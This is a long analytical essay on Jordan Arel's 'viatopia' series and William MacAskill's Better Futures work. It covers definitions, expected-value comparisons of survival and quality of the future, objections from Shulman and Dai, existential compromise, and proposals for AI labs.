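# Jordan Arel on viatopia and steering toward good futures after AGI

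## Jordan Arel and the meaning of viatopia

Jordan Arel is an independent researcher who writes about what humanity should do if it survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. He publishes on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Arel argues that a civilisation that avoids extinction could still waste most of its potential, and that people should prepare now to decide what to do with AGI. His argument draws on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

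Arel's main series of essays, from October 2025, takes its central idea, viatopia, from the philosopher William MacAskill. A viatopia is a state of society that may be far from ideal but from which people can find their way to an excellent future. MacAskill coined the word and wrote its published definitions. Arel had been working toward something similar under other names, and his series covers questions that MacAskill has so far treated only briefly, such as who would have to agree to a viatopia and which projects might bring one closer.

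### Arel's route to the subject

Arel (2022) says he drafted a book in the summer of 2021, before he knew that a longtermist movement existed. His working titles were "Ways to Save the World" and "Paths to Utopia". Each chapter set out one strategy against existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the draft aside when his money ran out and his studies at the University of Southern California began, and he has not published it. In January 2022 he found the university's EA club, and that summer he moved to Berkeley to work on longtermist projects.

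Arel was surprised that most of his new colleagues concentrated on particular threats such as AI or engineered pandemics. He preferred what he calls broad longtermism, which means improving education, institutions, moral development and global coordination. Such improvements might help against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. According to figures he cited from a talk by Ben Todd, people in EA thought this work should get about 9% of the movement's resources, but it got less than 1%. Arel conceded that broad measures look close to intractable, but he defended them by citing Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture that advanced technology may make it easier to destroy the world than to protect it. If that is right, Arel thought, only very deep changes to society would be enough.

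In July 2024 Arel asked the Forum's staff for a public debate on whether to prioritise survival or the quality of the future, a question he took from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The Forum held it from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users to mark on a scale how far they agreed that the next unit of effort is better directed at reducing the chance of extinction than at improving the futures in which we survive. Arel began an essay for the debate and wrote more than he had intended. He posted a summary at the end of June, and by October the full text was 35,000 words long and still unfinished.

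The viatopia series draws on that essay. Arel wrote the series for a competition connected with the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, posted a first version on 21 October 2025 and replaced it with a corrected one on 31 October. According to Arel's *Building Cooperative Viatopia* (2025), the first of the series' four parts comments on two essays from the collection, the second gives the theory, the third asks what AI companies, governments and the public could each do, and the fourth lists projects. He planned two further parts, on a market that prices all side effects and on raising children, but neither appears among the posts on his Forum profile, which runs to September 2026. The profile shows that the four corrected essays scored between 5 and 10 points each in readers' votes and received one comment in total.

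### What the word means

In *Better Futures*, a series about how good the future will be if humanity survives, MacAskill (2025) defines viatopia as a condition in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes", even if nobody yet knows what those outcomes are. He says such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, allow many moral outlooks to flourish, keep many futures open, and make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes. MacAskill calls moving closer to this condition the key priority in the world today. He doesn't discuss it further in the series, but promises to write more.

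He returned to the concept on 7 January 2026 in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The new wording stresses that viatopia is a transitional stage. In a footnote, he defines the best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and calls its value V. A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least V/2. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks that a benevolent dictator's seizure of power spoils whatever follows can count the seizure against the outcome.

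Some odd cases meet the threshold. Suppose a society has a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction, scored as zero. Its expected value is 0.55V, so it qualifies even though its existential risk is high. A society certain to end up with 60% of the best feasible value also qualifies, although it will never reach a near-best future, which *Better Futures* defines as one with at least 90% of that value. MacAskill gives a second version for people who doubt that value fits on a numerical scale, in which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That version excludes both cases and seems closer to what his prose describes. The present world falls far short of both versions. MacAskill's illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and, given survival, a future a tenth as good as it could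 be, which give an expected value of 0.08V.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two rivals, utopianism and protopianism. Utopianism means working out the ideal society and heading for it. MacAskill objects that every generation has been confident about its ideal and its descendants have found the mistakes obvious, so we should expect the same of ours. Protopianism is Kevin Kelly's name for step-by-step improvement, which Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. A protopian has no overall destination and fixes the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill likens this to climbing whichever slope is underfoot without asking where the highest hill is. He thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once and somebody has to rank them. For example, a protopian has no clear way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down and invest in wisdom and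 coordination, and may choose the short-term gain.

To describe what a viatopian would aim at, MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which any rational person wants whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods of its own: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions for steering well. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, options should stay open, and the whole arrangement should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional. Simon, a commenter on the Forum, pointed out that a protopian would pursue most of the same goods and asked where the two outlooks recommend different actions. The essay's one example is the question about the speed of AI, and MacAskill does not say which answer a viatopian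 should give.

Viatopia also differs from the long reflection, an older proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord in which humanity first makes itself safe from calamity and then debates the nature of the good life before committing to anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form a viatopia could take. He wants the wider term because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking so fast that the reflection might take little calendar time, and a definition should not assume a long wait. Another possible form is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave.

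### Whether anyone can describe a waystation

The case for viatopia over utopia depends on the claim that we can recognise a good intermediate state without knowing the destination. David Mathers, another commenter, doubted this, asking why people who are bad at saying what utopia would look like should be any better at saying what viatopia would look like. If they are no better, switching to viatopia gains nothing and could do harm.

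MacAskill begins to answer this in his essay with two comparisons. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education keeps options open, and lost travellers can head for high ground before they know which way is home. These are fair examples, but in both cases many people have done the same thing before and told others how it went, and nobody has done that with a viatopia. The answer works best for the simpler items on MacAskill's list. We can see without a theory of the good life that a society with less war and less risk of catastrophe is better placed for nearly any future its members might want.

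It works much less well for the conditions about reflection, which Wei Dai criticized. Dai wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the great majority seem to lack both the mental capacity and the sound philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values. AI may well make this worse. Dai thought a solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical questions ought to be settled) so convincing that everyone came to accept it. Viatopia is meant to be easier to specify than utopia, but if Dai is right, designing it still involves part of the same difficulty.

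Arel's comment, posted before either of these, was enthusiastic. He made the claim now in dispute, that we don't need to figure everything out, only the right processes and intermediate conditions.

### From "Paths to Utopia" to Deep Reflection

Arel's terms have shifted several times, and posts written a few months apart can use the same phrase for different things. The June summary, *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (Arel, 2025), called the whole enterprise "Optimal Reflection". The term meant whichever process of examining all crucial considerations has the highest expected value, once we balance how feasible the process is, how good a strategy it yields, and whether anyone can act on the result. Arel uses Bostrom's term "crucial consideration" for any factor that could materially change the value of the future and that we must understand to act well.

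He named three candidates. One was the long reflection. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out and carry out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The third was Owen Cotton-Barratt's "good reflective governance", in which institutions keep re-examining their own aims and methods.

Optimal Reflection had stages, starting with "seed reflection", a process or state of humanity that reliably grows into "deep reflection". In that late stage, people research all the crucial considerations directly. Arel said that a worldwide form of seed reflection was the subject of his own unpublished book and, he believed, what MacAskill called viatopia. He said this some weeks before *Better Futures* came out. He had asked MacAskill for feedback on his essay, and MacAskill had shared his own series in return.

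By October Arel had dropped the term "Optimal Reflection" and was using "Deep Reflection" for the whole process of comprehensively examining all crucial considerations and then putting the results into practice. He had also replaced "seed reflection" with "viatopia" as the name for the condition that leads to this process. In a January 2026 comment, he used "deep reflection" differently, for a state in which society has finished reflecting and is also likely to act on what it has learned. He placed this state just before humanity realises its potential, as the thing a viatopia should be moving us toward. In all these versions, an attainable social condition comes first and a full examination of what matters comes afterwards.

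Arel says that he and MacAskill arrived at viatopia-like ideas independently. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it against the book. His 2022 account describes a set of strategies for preventing existential risk, which differs considerably from an intermediate society on course for a near-best future. But in 2025 he recalled that about half of the draft concerned the quality of the future. He lists two more points of agreement. Both men think early decisions may set civilisation's long-run course, and that advanced AI makes this more likely. Both also hope great abundance will allow a bargain between people with very different aims, which Arel calls existential compromise and MacAskill calls a grand bargain.

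Arel acknowledges learning from MacAskill, most importantly the idea of pursuing the good *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever is in fact good because it is good. Wanting the good *de re* means being attached to a particular thing that one takes to be good. Suppose two people are both working toward a galaxy full of happy minds, and they discover that something else would be far better. The person who wants the good *de dicto* would change course, while the person who wants it *de re* would carry on. Arel thinks the *de dicto* attitude is essential for reliably reaching a great future, and he says he had not articulated it before. It also fits viatopia closely, since people who will not revise their vision of the future have little use for a pause in which to reconsider it.

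MacAskill and Forethought, the research organisation that published *Better Futures*, also influenced how Arel thinks about power. His early approach was realpolitik. He wanted to find whichever party was going to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead that its rivals cannot overcome) and influence that party. He now gives cooperation a more central place, though he still thinks the earlier approach matters in some scenarios.

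### How Arel wrote the series

In a note at the head of the corrected essays, Arel says that he used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to ghostwrite most of the October series, and that the original series took three days. He says that the large majority of the ideas are his and that the third essay is an excerpt from his own unfinished work. He edited the rest heavily, but the version he submitted to the competition still contained obvious mistakes and some very subtle ones that embarrassed him, and he warns that others may remain. He also complains that Claude tended to call things "the best" or "the most important" without strong evidence.

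A comparison of the two versions supports him. Arel's *(outdated version) Why Viatopia is Important* (2025) misdescribed MacAskill's idea of "bootstrapping to viatopia". MacAskill's idea is that research into viatopia keeps raising new questions, and that each gives people a reason to put off irreversible decisions, as when a global constitutional convention extends its own term. In the first version, Arel presented his own idea as the core of this, namely that decision-makers will stop to compare proposals if many attractive ones are ready in advance. He separates the two ideas in the corrected essay. In the first version, he also credited Anthony Aguirre, who argues for keeping the future human, with a wish to let values evolve slowly. In the corrected version, Arel explains that Aguirre's main concern is keeping AI under control and that the point about values is his own addition.

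Other corrections soften claims. The earlier version called work on values and institutions perhaps "the highest-leverage" thing to do before AGI, while the corrected essay says it "may represent high-leverage" work. Viatopia went from "politically feasible" to "potentially more politically feasible" than comprehensive reflection, though the summary at the top of the corrected essay still calls it politically feasible without qualification. In the June post, written before the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arel was similarly cautious, calling a worldwide seed reflection only "perhaps the most politically feasible short-term target".

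## Deciding whether to work on survival or on the quality of the future

Work on viatopia competes with work on preventing extinction for people and money. Longtermists have mostly put survival first, and a good future does depend on it. Arel thinks survival may nonetheless be the wrong priority for the next person or dollar. He argues that so many things must go right for the future to be good that survival alone would leave most of its potential value unrealised. He also gives a rough calculation comparing reflection with AI safety. MacAskill's simpler argument for a similar conclusion is an easier place to start.

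### MacAskill's estimate of scale

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by how good the future will be if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Failing to survive covers anything that soon locks in a future worth roughly nothing, so a takeover by a valueless AI counts even if people live through it.

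Multiplying the earlier illustrative figures, 80% for survival and 10% for quality, gives 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible while leaving survival at 80% would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these figures, the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. For a single percentage point the ratio is 8, since a point of quality adds 0.008 and a point of survival adds 0.001. The ratio for complete solutions is higher because quality has 4.5 times as much room to improve, with 90 points left to gain compared with 20 for survival.

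MacAskill says the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. He cites forecasts of extinction risk this century of 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk. One commenter thought such numbers far too low, because the people who have spent longest on AI alignment are the most worried. Another replied that people who are already worried are the ones who enter the field. MacAskill said in the LessWrong discussion that he puts the risk a little below 20%. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because quality would still be nine times as large a problem if survival were only 50% likely. Survival becomes the larger problem only if its chance drops below 10%.

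He also suspects that the worlds we rescue will be worse than average. If one person's work makes the difference between survival and catastrophe, then everyone else has failed to deal with the danger, and such a world is probably going badly in other ways. A commenter answered that competition between companies and countries causes much of the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress, so the worlds at risk could turn out well. MacAskill broadly agreed about the history but doubted that it carries over to a world with AGI, and he was torn about how centralised that world should be.

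In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he concludes that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. He thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but that the same effort would probably make less progress on it.

### A hundred things to get right

No forecasts support the 10% figure for quality. In *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give philosophical reasons for a low figure. They count a future as half as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best one and near-term extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with no war and little suffering, and argue that even this could fall far short of the best future.

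In population ethics, no choice of population looks good on every reasonable view. If every additional happy life makes the world better, a small population leaves out nearly all the happy lives that the resources of the galaxies could have supported. On other views, a life improves the world only if it is good enough, so a vast population of modestly happy people could be a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same difficulty in how we treat digital minds, what we take wellbeing to be, and who gets the resources of space.

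They suggest thinking of value as a product of factors, so that a low score on any one makes the whole product low. In their toy model, each of N factors independently takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the product is 0.5^N, or about 0.03 with five factors. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, about 15 times as much.

Arel's version has many more factors and more kinds of factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill count qualities that the future itself must have, while Arel counts every crucial consideration, including what different technologies will do, how to keep options open, and how institutions can find out what is true. He thinks that there are dozens to over a hundred of these considerations, that some could change the value of the future by a factor of two, ten or more, and that they multiply in expectation. If missing one consideration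 halves the value, missing three leaves one eighth of it. If a hundred considerations instead added up, each contributing 1%, missing three would reduce the value by 3%.

From this Arel concludes that examining all the considerations together is worth orders of magnitude more than working on them one at a time. He also thinks single-issue work can backfire, because a change that helps with one consideration may do harm through another that nobody has studied. In June 2025, he expected this comprehensive reflection to be far more valuable than work on AI sentience, space governance or preventing vast suffering.

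The longer list is also a weakness, because some of its considerations overlap. Good institutions for finding the truth matter mainly because they help people get questions like population ethics right. If we multiply by a factor for the institutions and again by a factor for population ethics, we count some of the same loss twice. Arel's considerations are probably much less independent than the factors in the toy model, and a hundred of them may be more like ten independent ones. The October series gives categories and sample questions but doesn't estimate how much each consideration matters, so readers can't tell how much they overlap.

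### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, raised a more basic problem on 10 August 2025. He was responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument in a comment under their *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. Arel describes the comment as a critique of his own framework and links to a retracted copy. Shulman retracted that copy only because it was a duplicate, and the original is still posted.

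Shulman grants that if value depends on many factors multiplied together, the future will probably achieve a tiny fraction of what it could, so there seems to be much to gain. But the same assumption implies that people will still get many factors wrong after any intervention. Multiplying value by ten may be easier in such a world, but going from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth achieves almost nothing compared with reaching the optimum. He concludes that most of the value at stake lies in worlds where wiser, richer and better-coordinated people get things right systematically. The useful work there is averting disasters that would prevent that, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

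Suppose there are 100 independent considerations, Arel's upper figure, that each miss halves the value, and that people have an even chance of getting each one right. The expected value is then about three ten-trillionths of the maximum. Improving the odds to 60% on every consideration raises the expected value more than 600-fold, but only to about two ten-billionths of the maximum.

MacAskill replied the next day that it depends on the number of factors: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." He suggested that the best opportunities may lie where value is multiplicative but the factors are few. One could also focus on worlds that have all but one of the factors right, or improve all the factors together. This reply helps *No Easy Eutopia* more than it helps Arel, because Arel counts dozens to over a hundred factors, a range that includes the number at which MacAskill concedes the point.

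MacAskill accepts the objection where the future goes well because people come to agree on the right values and act on them, but rejects it where a good future is easy to reach because the true morality sets a low upper limit on value. Less may be at stake on a theory on which a modest utopia is already close to perfect than on one where value grows with every galaxy, and treating "100%" as equal on both would be arbitrary.

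Moorhouse added that linking the factors can greatly raise the expected value without improving any single factor on average. In the toy model, the expected value is 1/32 if the five factors are independent and 1/6 if they always rise and fall together. Moorhouse thought that averting a disaster in an otherwise promising world, as Shulman recommends, could be one way to link them.

Arel replies that Shulman has given the answer himself. Robust worlds are ones where people reason better, and Arel expects AI research on large strategic questions to improve their reasoning. He also hopes to find a few good proxies for progress, just as people in AI safety have found useful things to do without solving the whole problem.

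The reply is partly right. If people have a 95% chance of getting each of 100 considerations right, they get all of them right only 0.6% of the time. If each miss halves the value, they can expect about 8% of the maximum. Raising the chance to 99% for every consideration would increase that to about 61%, while settling one consideration for certain and leaving the rest at 95% would raise the expected value by less than 3%. So a general improvement in reasoning is worth far more than fixing one issue, as Arel says.

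But the reply assumes that AI will make us much more reliable on all these questions at once, and several of them have no agreed test. Nobody can check a theory of population ethics the way mathematicians check a proof, which is the difficulty Dai raised about viatopia. If many people consult AI systems with the same blind spot, they will also make the same mistake. And even if the answers are right, someone has to act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that future decision-makers could hold the correct moral beliefs and not care.

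Arel's reply also brings him close to Shulman's position. If a good future depends mostly on better reasoning, then the priority now is to improve that reasoning and protect it from disruption, and it matters much less whether there are ten considerations or a hundred.

### Arel's comparison with AI safety

The calculation Arel published in June 2025 doesn't depend on the number of considerations. It compares work on what he then called Optimal Reflection with work on AI safety, which stands in for "Extinction Security", his term for permanent safety from avoidable human extinction. He lists the conditions under which the next unit of work on reflection would be worth at least as much:

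- reflection is at most 33% likely and Extinction Security at least 44% likely;
- successful reflection makes the future at least ten times as valuable;
- reflection is at least as tractable as Extinction Security at the margin;
- work on reflection does not significantly raise the risk of extinction.

Arel's public summary prints no formula, but this reconstruction reproduces his figures:

V = E[1 + R(M − 1)]

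V is the expected value of the future, E is the chance of Extinction Security, and R is the chance of successful reflection if humanity survives. Extinction is worth 0, survival without successful reflection is worth 1, and survival with it is worth M.

A small increase in E is worth 1 + R(M − 1) per unit, and a small increase in R is worth E(M − 1). At Arel's figures of E = 4/9 (44%), R = 1/3 (33%) and M = 10 (a tenfold increase), both equal 4, so equal gains in the two chances are equally valuable. The second expression divided by the first measures the advantage of reflection over survival. As M grows without limit, this ratio approaches E/R, which is 4/3 at Arel's figures. He reports the same limit and finds it surprising that, even if reflection were infinitely valuable, increasing its chance would be worth only a third more than increasing the chance of survival. The advantage is limited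 because reflection requires survivors, so anything that makes reflection more valuable also makes survival more valuable.

Arel infers that the size of M hardly matters once M is at least ten. The table gives the ratio in favour of reflection for other probabilities.

| Probabilities | M = 2 | M = 10 | M without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 4/9, R = 1/3 (Arel's break-even) | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
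| E = 0.8, R = 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.8 | 8 |
| E = 0.8, R = 0.01 | 0.79 | 6.6 | 80 |

His finding depends on the break-even probabilities, especially R, the probability that reflection succeeds. Going from a tenfold gain to an unlimited one raises the ratio by a third when R is 33%, roughly doubles it at 10%, and multiplies it about twelvefold at 1%. Arel thinks almost nobody is working on reflection, so R could easily be well below a third, and then M matters a great deal. M also matters when it is small, because if reflection only doubles the value of the future, survival wins whatever the probabilities are.

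The 8 in the second row is also what MacAskill's figures give for a single percentage point. The two models are nearly the same, and with those inputs they favour quality before we account for how hard it is to gain a percentage point.

The formula also gives no future a negative value. If some surviving futures are worse than extinction, survival is worth less than the formula implies, and the case for improving quality is stronger. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledged that the series leaves out such futures too, though he doesn't think they should be ignored. Arel also leaves out the possibility that reflection might help humanity avoid dangerous technologies that come after AI, though he suspects this could be its main benefit.

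People who accept the numbers could still propose getting AI under control first and reflecting afterwards. Arel answers that this may not be possible, because the threat from humans might arrive before the threat from AI. A powerful group of people could lock in their values using moderately capable AI and the money and influence they already have, whereas an AI would have to build up power from nothing. This is a good reason to start reflecting early, but it is at least as good a reason to work directly on preventing a seizure of power, which is close to what Shulman recommends.

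### Neglectedness and the factor of five

At Arel's break-even point, the choice depends on whether the chance of survival or the chance of reflection is easier to raise. He thinks reflection is easier, mainly because so few people have tried. He very roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on reflection. He expects such a small field to have easy opportunities left, such as founding the first organisation devoted to it, and thinks early attempts would be valuable because they would help show whether progress is possible. In a 2026 comment, he widened his estimate of the gap to "a couple orders of magnitude" but gave no new count.

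One reason MacAskill gives to expect the gap to last is that most people badly want to survive the next decade, while few care nearly as much about avoiding a subtle moral mistake thousands of years away. He says Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. A commenter objected that the wish to survive may not protect us, because each AI company can take risks it would rather nobody took, since its rivals will take them anyway. MacAskill somewhat disagreed but called this plausible.

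Arel's main result is that work on reflection is "plausibly five times higher" in expected value than work on AI safety. The public summary doesn't give the probabilities or tractability estimates behind this figure, so readers can't check it. Many combinations would produce a similar result. At the break-even probabilities, reflection would have to be five times as tractable. With E = 0.8, R = 0.1 and M = 10, a tractability advantage of about 1.3 would be enough. If each new person contributes in inverse proportion to the number already there, headcounts of 1,200 and 100 give a factor of twelve, so Arel must have used other probabilities or a different rule. He kept the detailed model in documents that he offered to reviewers, and he says in a disclaimer that he does "not endorse any of the conclusions at present".

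A field can also be neglected because there is little to do in it. David Manheim raised this possibility in a post for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on whether increasing the value of futures is tractable. MacAskill thinks that if his own argument fails, it fails on tractability. He points out that AI safety and protection against engineered pandemics looked hopeless a decade ago and became tractable because people worked on them, though he has picked two cases that turned out well. Arel wrote in the same 2026 comment that so few people have looked at trajectory change (improving the future by means other than preventing extinction) that it is hard to say how tractable it is, and that at least a few people should look. The evidence supports Arel's claim much better than the much stronger claim of a factor of five.

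### What Forum users thought

Arel hopes to recruit from people who already care about the quality of the future. As evidence, he cites the poll from the Forum's debate week, and reports that the mean and median both leaned very slightly toward quality. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) shows each commenter's first and latest positions.

The respondents were Forum users who chose to take part publicly, during a debate. They were close to evenly divided, but we cannot infer from this what longtermists in general believe, or how many of those who favoured quality would change jobs to work on it.

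The voters also disagreed about what they were voting on. One, who thought AI risk deserved the most attention, wrote in the *Discussion Thread* that the danger from AI is almost entirely about how good the future will be, because intelligence that began on Earth would carry on even if all humans died. Arel's June calculation classes AI safety as survival work, so some of the people he counts as possible recruits for reflection may have been voting for the survival work he was comparing it with.

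## Designing a viatopia and winning agreement to it

If reflection deserves effort now, someone has to work out what the intermediate society would look like and why people with little interest in the far future would accept it. Arel wants to start before AGI arrives because of what he calls the instrumental commoditization thesis, which holds that as AI improves, carrying out a plan becomes trivial and choosing the plan becomes the hard part. People who suddenly gain that much power will be under pressure to act, so they will tend to use whatever institutional designs are already available. A well-developed proposal would then have far more influence than a vague idea that needs years of work.

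### Whether carrying out plans becomes easy

In late 2026, the thesis fits some kinds of work much better than others. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to reach the economy with long delays. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

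People disagree about how long the delays will last. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. Arel assumes a fast transformation, writing that AI will "very soon" let us implement nearly any design we can specify. If the transformation is slow, people will have time to develop designs after AGI arrives, so having them ready beforehand matters less.

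Institutions may lag even further behind than factories. An AI can draft a constitution in minutes, but people still have to ratify it and obey it. Arel calls winning agreement perhaps the primary challenge of Deep Reflection. Much of the work of creating a viatopia is winning agreement, so the thesis is least convincing when applied to viatopia.

AI might also take over choosing values and strategic direction. In the first version of his essay, Arel called these "perhaps the last things that will be fully automated". In the corrected version, he says they may be the final areas of human advantage, which we either can't or don't want to automate. Under the new wording, AI might become able to choose well, and people might refuse to let it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked MacAskill whether a safe, aligned superintelligence wouldn't be much better suited to these questions than humans.

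Arel partly agrees, since he expects sufficiently advanced AI to generate strategy better than people can. But such an AI could presumably also produce a thousand designs for institutions in an afternoon, so designs written by people in 2026 would add little. The early designs might still matter if people had spent years arguing about them and come to trust them. That is a decent reason to start now, though it favours public debate over collecting many proposals.

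Even if people refuse to automate the choice of which future to pursue, competition could set the direction without anyone choosing it. In a Forum comment, Arel worries that if power is scattered and nobody coordinates, competition will push AI toward the most profitable technologies, even where they are harmful.

### Two ways to delay irreversible choices

In MacAskill's "bootstrapping", a constitutional convention keeps extending its own term, so people can start with a small commitment instead of agreeing at the outset to a very long wait.

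Arel wants his own idea, the "diversity mechanism", to produce the first pause. If leaders have only one or two designs when AGI arrives, they may simply adopt one, but he expects dozens of attractive designs to make them stop and compare. Bootstrapping can then prolong the pause.

A leader who already prefers one design has no reason to stop, however many others exist. A long list could even help him, because it is more likely to include something close to what he already wanted, with respectable arguments for it. The mechanism works better where several parties prefer different designs and each can block the others. Sharing power forces them to compare options, and the designs give them definite ones. In the first version, Arel added that labs, governments and the public would each be more likely to find a design they liked. But each group could like a different design, and they would still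 have to agree on one.

Bootstrapping also requires everyone outside the convention to wait. Another of Forethought's readers doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down, and asked how the companies and the people affected would agree before making irreversible changes. Arel also worried in a comment that humanity may not be nearly patient enough, even if superintelligence makes the reflection much quicker.

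Society can also wait too long. A third reader proposed that it should never give a final answer about how to live, and Arel thinks that continual reflection of the kind Cotton-Barratt describes may be better than one grand reflection. But if the convention never ends, whoever governs in the meantime governs indefinitely, and may use new questions as a reason to postpone elections.

### Freedom against value

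Arel sees a conflict between letting people choose and making the future as good as possible. People sometimes take a path that makes the alternatives increasingly hard to reach, even though they would prefer one of those alternatives if they had experienced both. Stopping them may protect the value of the future, but it limits their freedom. Arel wants a viatopia to preserve as much freedom and future value as it can.

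Arel suggests a "metatopia", in which many viatopias run in parallel, in different places or in simulation, and learn from one another. He takes the idea partly from Scott Alexander's "Atomic Communitarianism" and partly from an option that Holden Karnofsky calls "meta". Individuals and communities would design their own living conditions and change them as they saw what worked.

This would settle many disagreements about daily life. People who don't want AI advisers, for example, wouldn't have to outvote people who consult them about everything. But whoever sets the common rules would still have to answer the hardest questions. Arel says the societies must coordinate enough that none destroys another. The rule-makers must also decide whether a community may forbid its members to leave, and whether parents may raise children who never learn that other communities exist. A central authority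 would need more power over all the societies to protect the people inside each one more thoroughly.

### Existential compromise

The bargain that Arel calls existential compromise would satisfy people who want ordinary lives and leave nearly everything else for people who want to maximise value. He took the idea from an example by Bostrom and Shulman. It involves "super-beneficiaries", hypothetical beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. Bostrom and Shulman compare three policies:

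- humans get 100% of resources;
- super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, would consider the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be over 90% as desirable as the first.

The compromise works because value rises in proportion to resources for the utilitarian but levels off for ordinary people. Suppose a share x of all resources gives people satisfaction of x/(x + k), where k is the share at which they are half satisfied. For 0.01% to give them 90% of the satisfaction of owning everything, k must be about 0.001%. This is less demanding than it sounds because the total is so large. Arel estimates that the far future could hold 10^52 human lives or more, so 0.01% would be enough for 10^48 lives, or over 10^38 for each person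 alive today. He says he might prefer a fairly modest utopia, at least for a while.

Some people's satisfaction doesn't level off in this way. Two of the twelve obstacles Arel lists are that people want more as they get more, and that they compete for status. Someone who cares about being ahead of others may regard a 0.01% share as a defeat, however many planets it contains. Others object to what happens outside their own share. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to create super-beneficiaries will not accept a larger share in exchange for allowing it.

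The smaller party also has to trust the larger one. In the example, super-beneficiaries would control 9,999 times as many resources as humans, so humans would need some protection in case the super-beneficiaries later decided to take humans' 0.01% for themselves.

Arel proposes a strict ban on leaving the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until Deep Reflection is finished and people can decide together what to do. The ban is meant to stop anyone from taking the resources of space before the bargain is complete. The choice of boundary matters because a ban at the edge of the galaxy would leave billions of star systems open to settlement during the reflection. In either case, whoever certifies that the reflection is complete controls access to everything beyond the boundary. Arel has also noted that settlements in deep space may be easy to defend. If so, a single group that broke the ban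 could keep the resources it took.

### What Arel asks of labs, governments and the public

Arel divides winning agreement into two tasks, which are persuading people to reflect before they make large changes that are hard to reverse and ensuring that they act on the results of that reflection. He thinks most people are content once they have enough, so a viatopia that offered security, health and abundance could be popular without anyone having to become a longtermist.

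He places considerable hope in the AI labs. He would like them to give policymakers early previews of both frightening and beneficial capabilities, explain viatopia to the public, cooperate with one another, and speed up applications that help people reflect. As evidence that they might, he notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for managing advanced AI with great care. He also cites OpenAI's nonprofit origins and the many effective altruists at Anthropic. He admits that some of this could be for show, and that each lab may believe it can benefit the public only by winning the race. But he thinks that once the labs have aligned advanced AI, they may "naturally revert" to public benefit as their main concern.

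Events in 2026 give this reading some support, since some leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidently worried and willing to say so in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping that voluntary slow-downs will become commonplace until the labs share safety standards.

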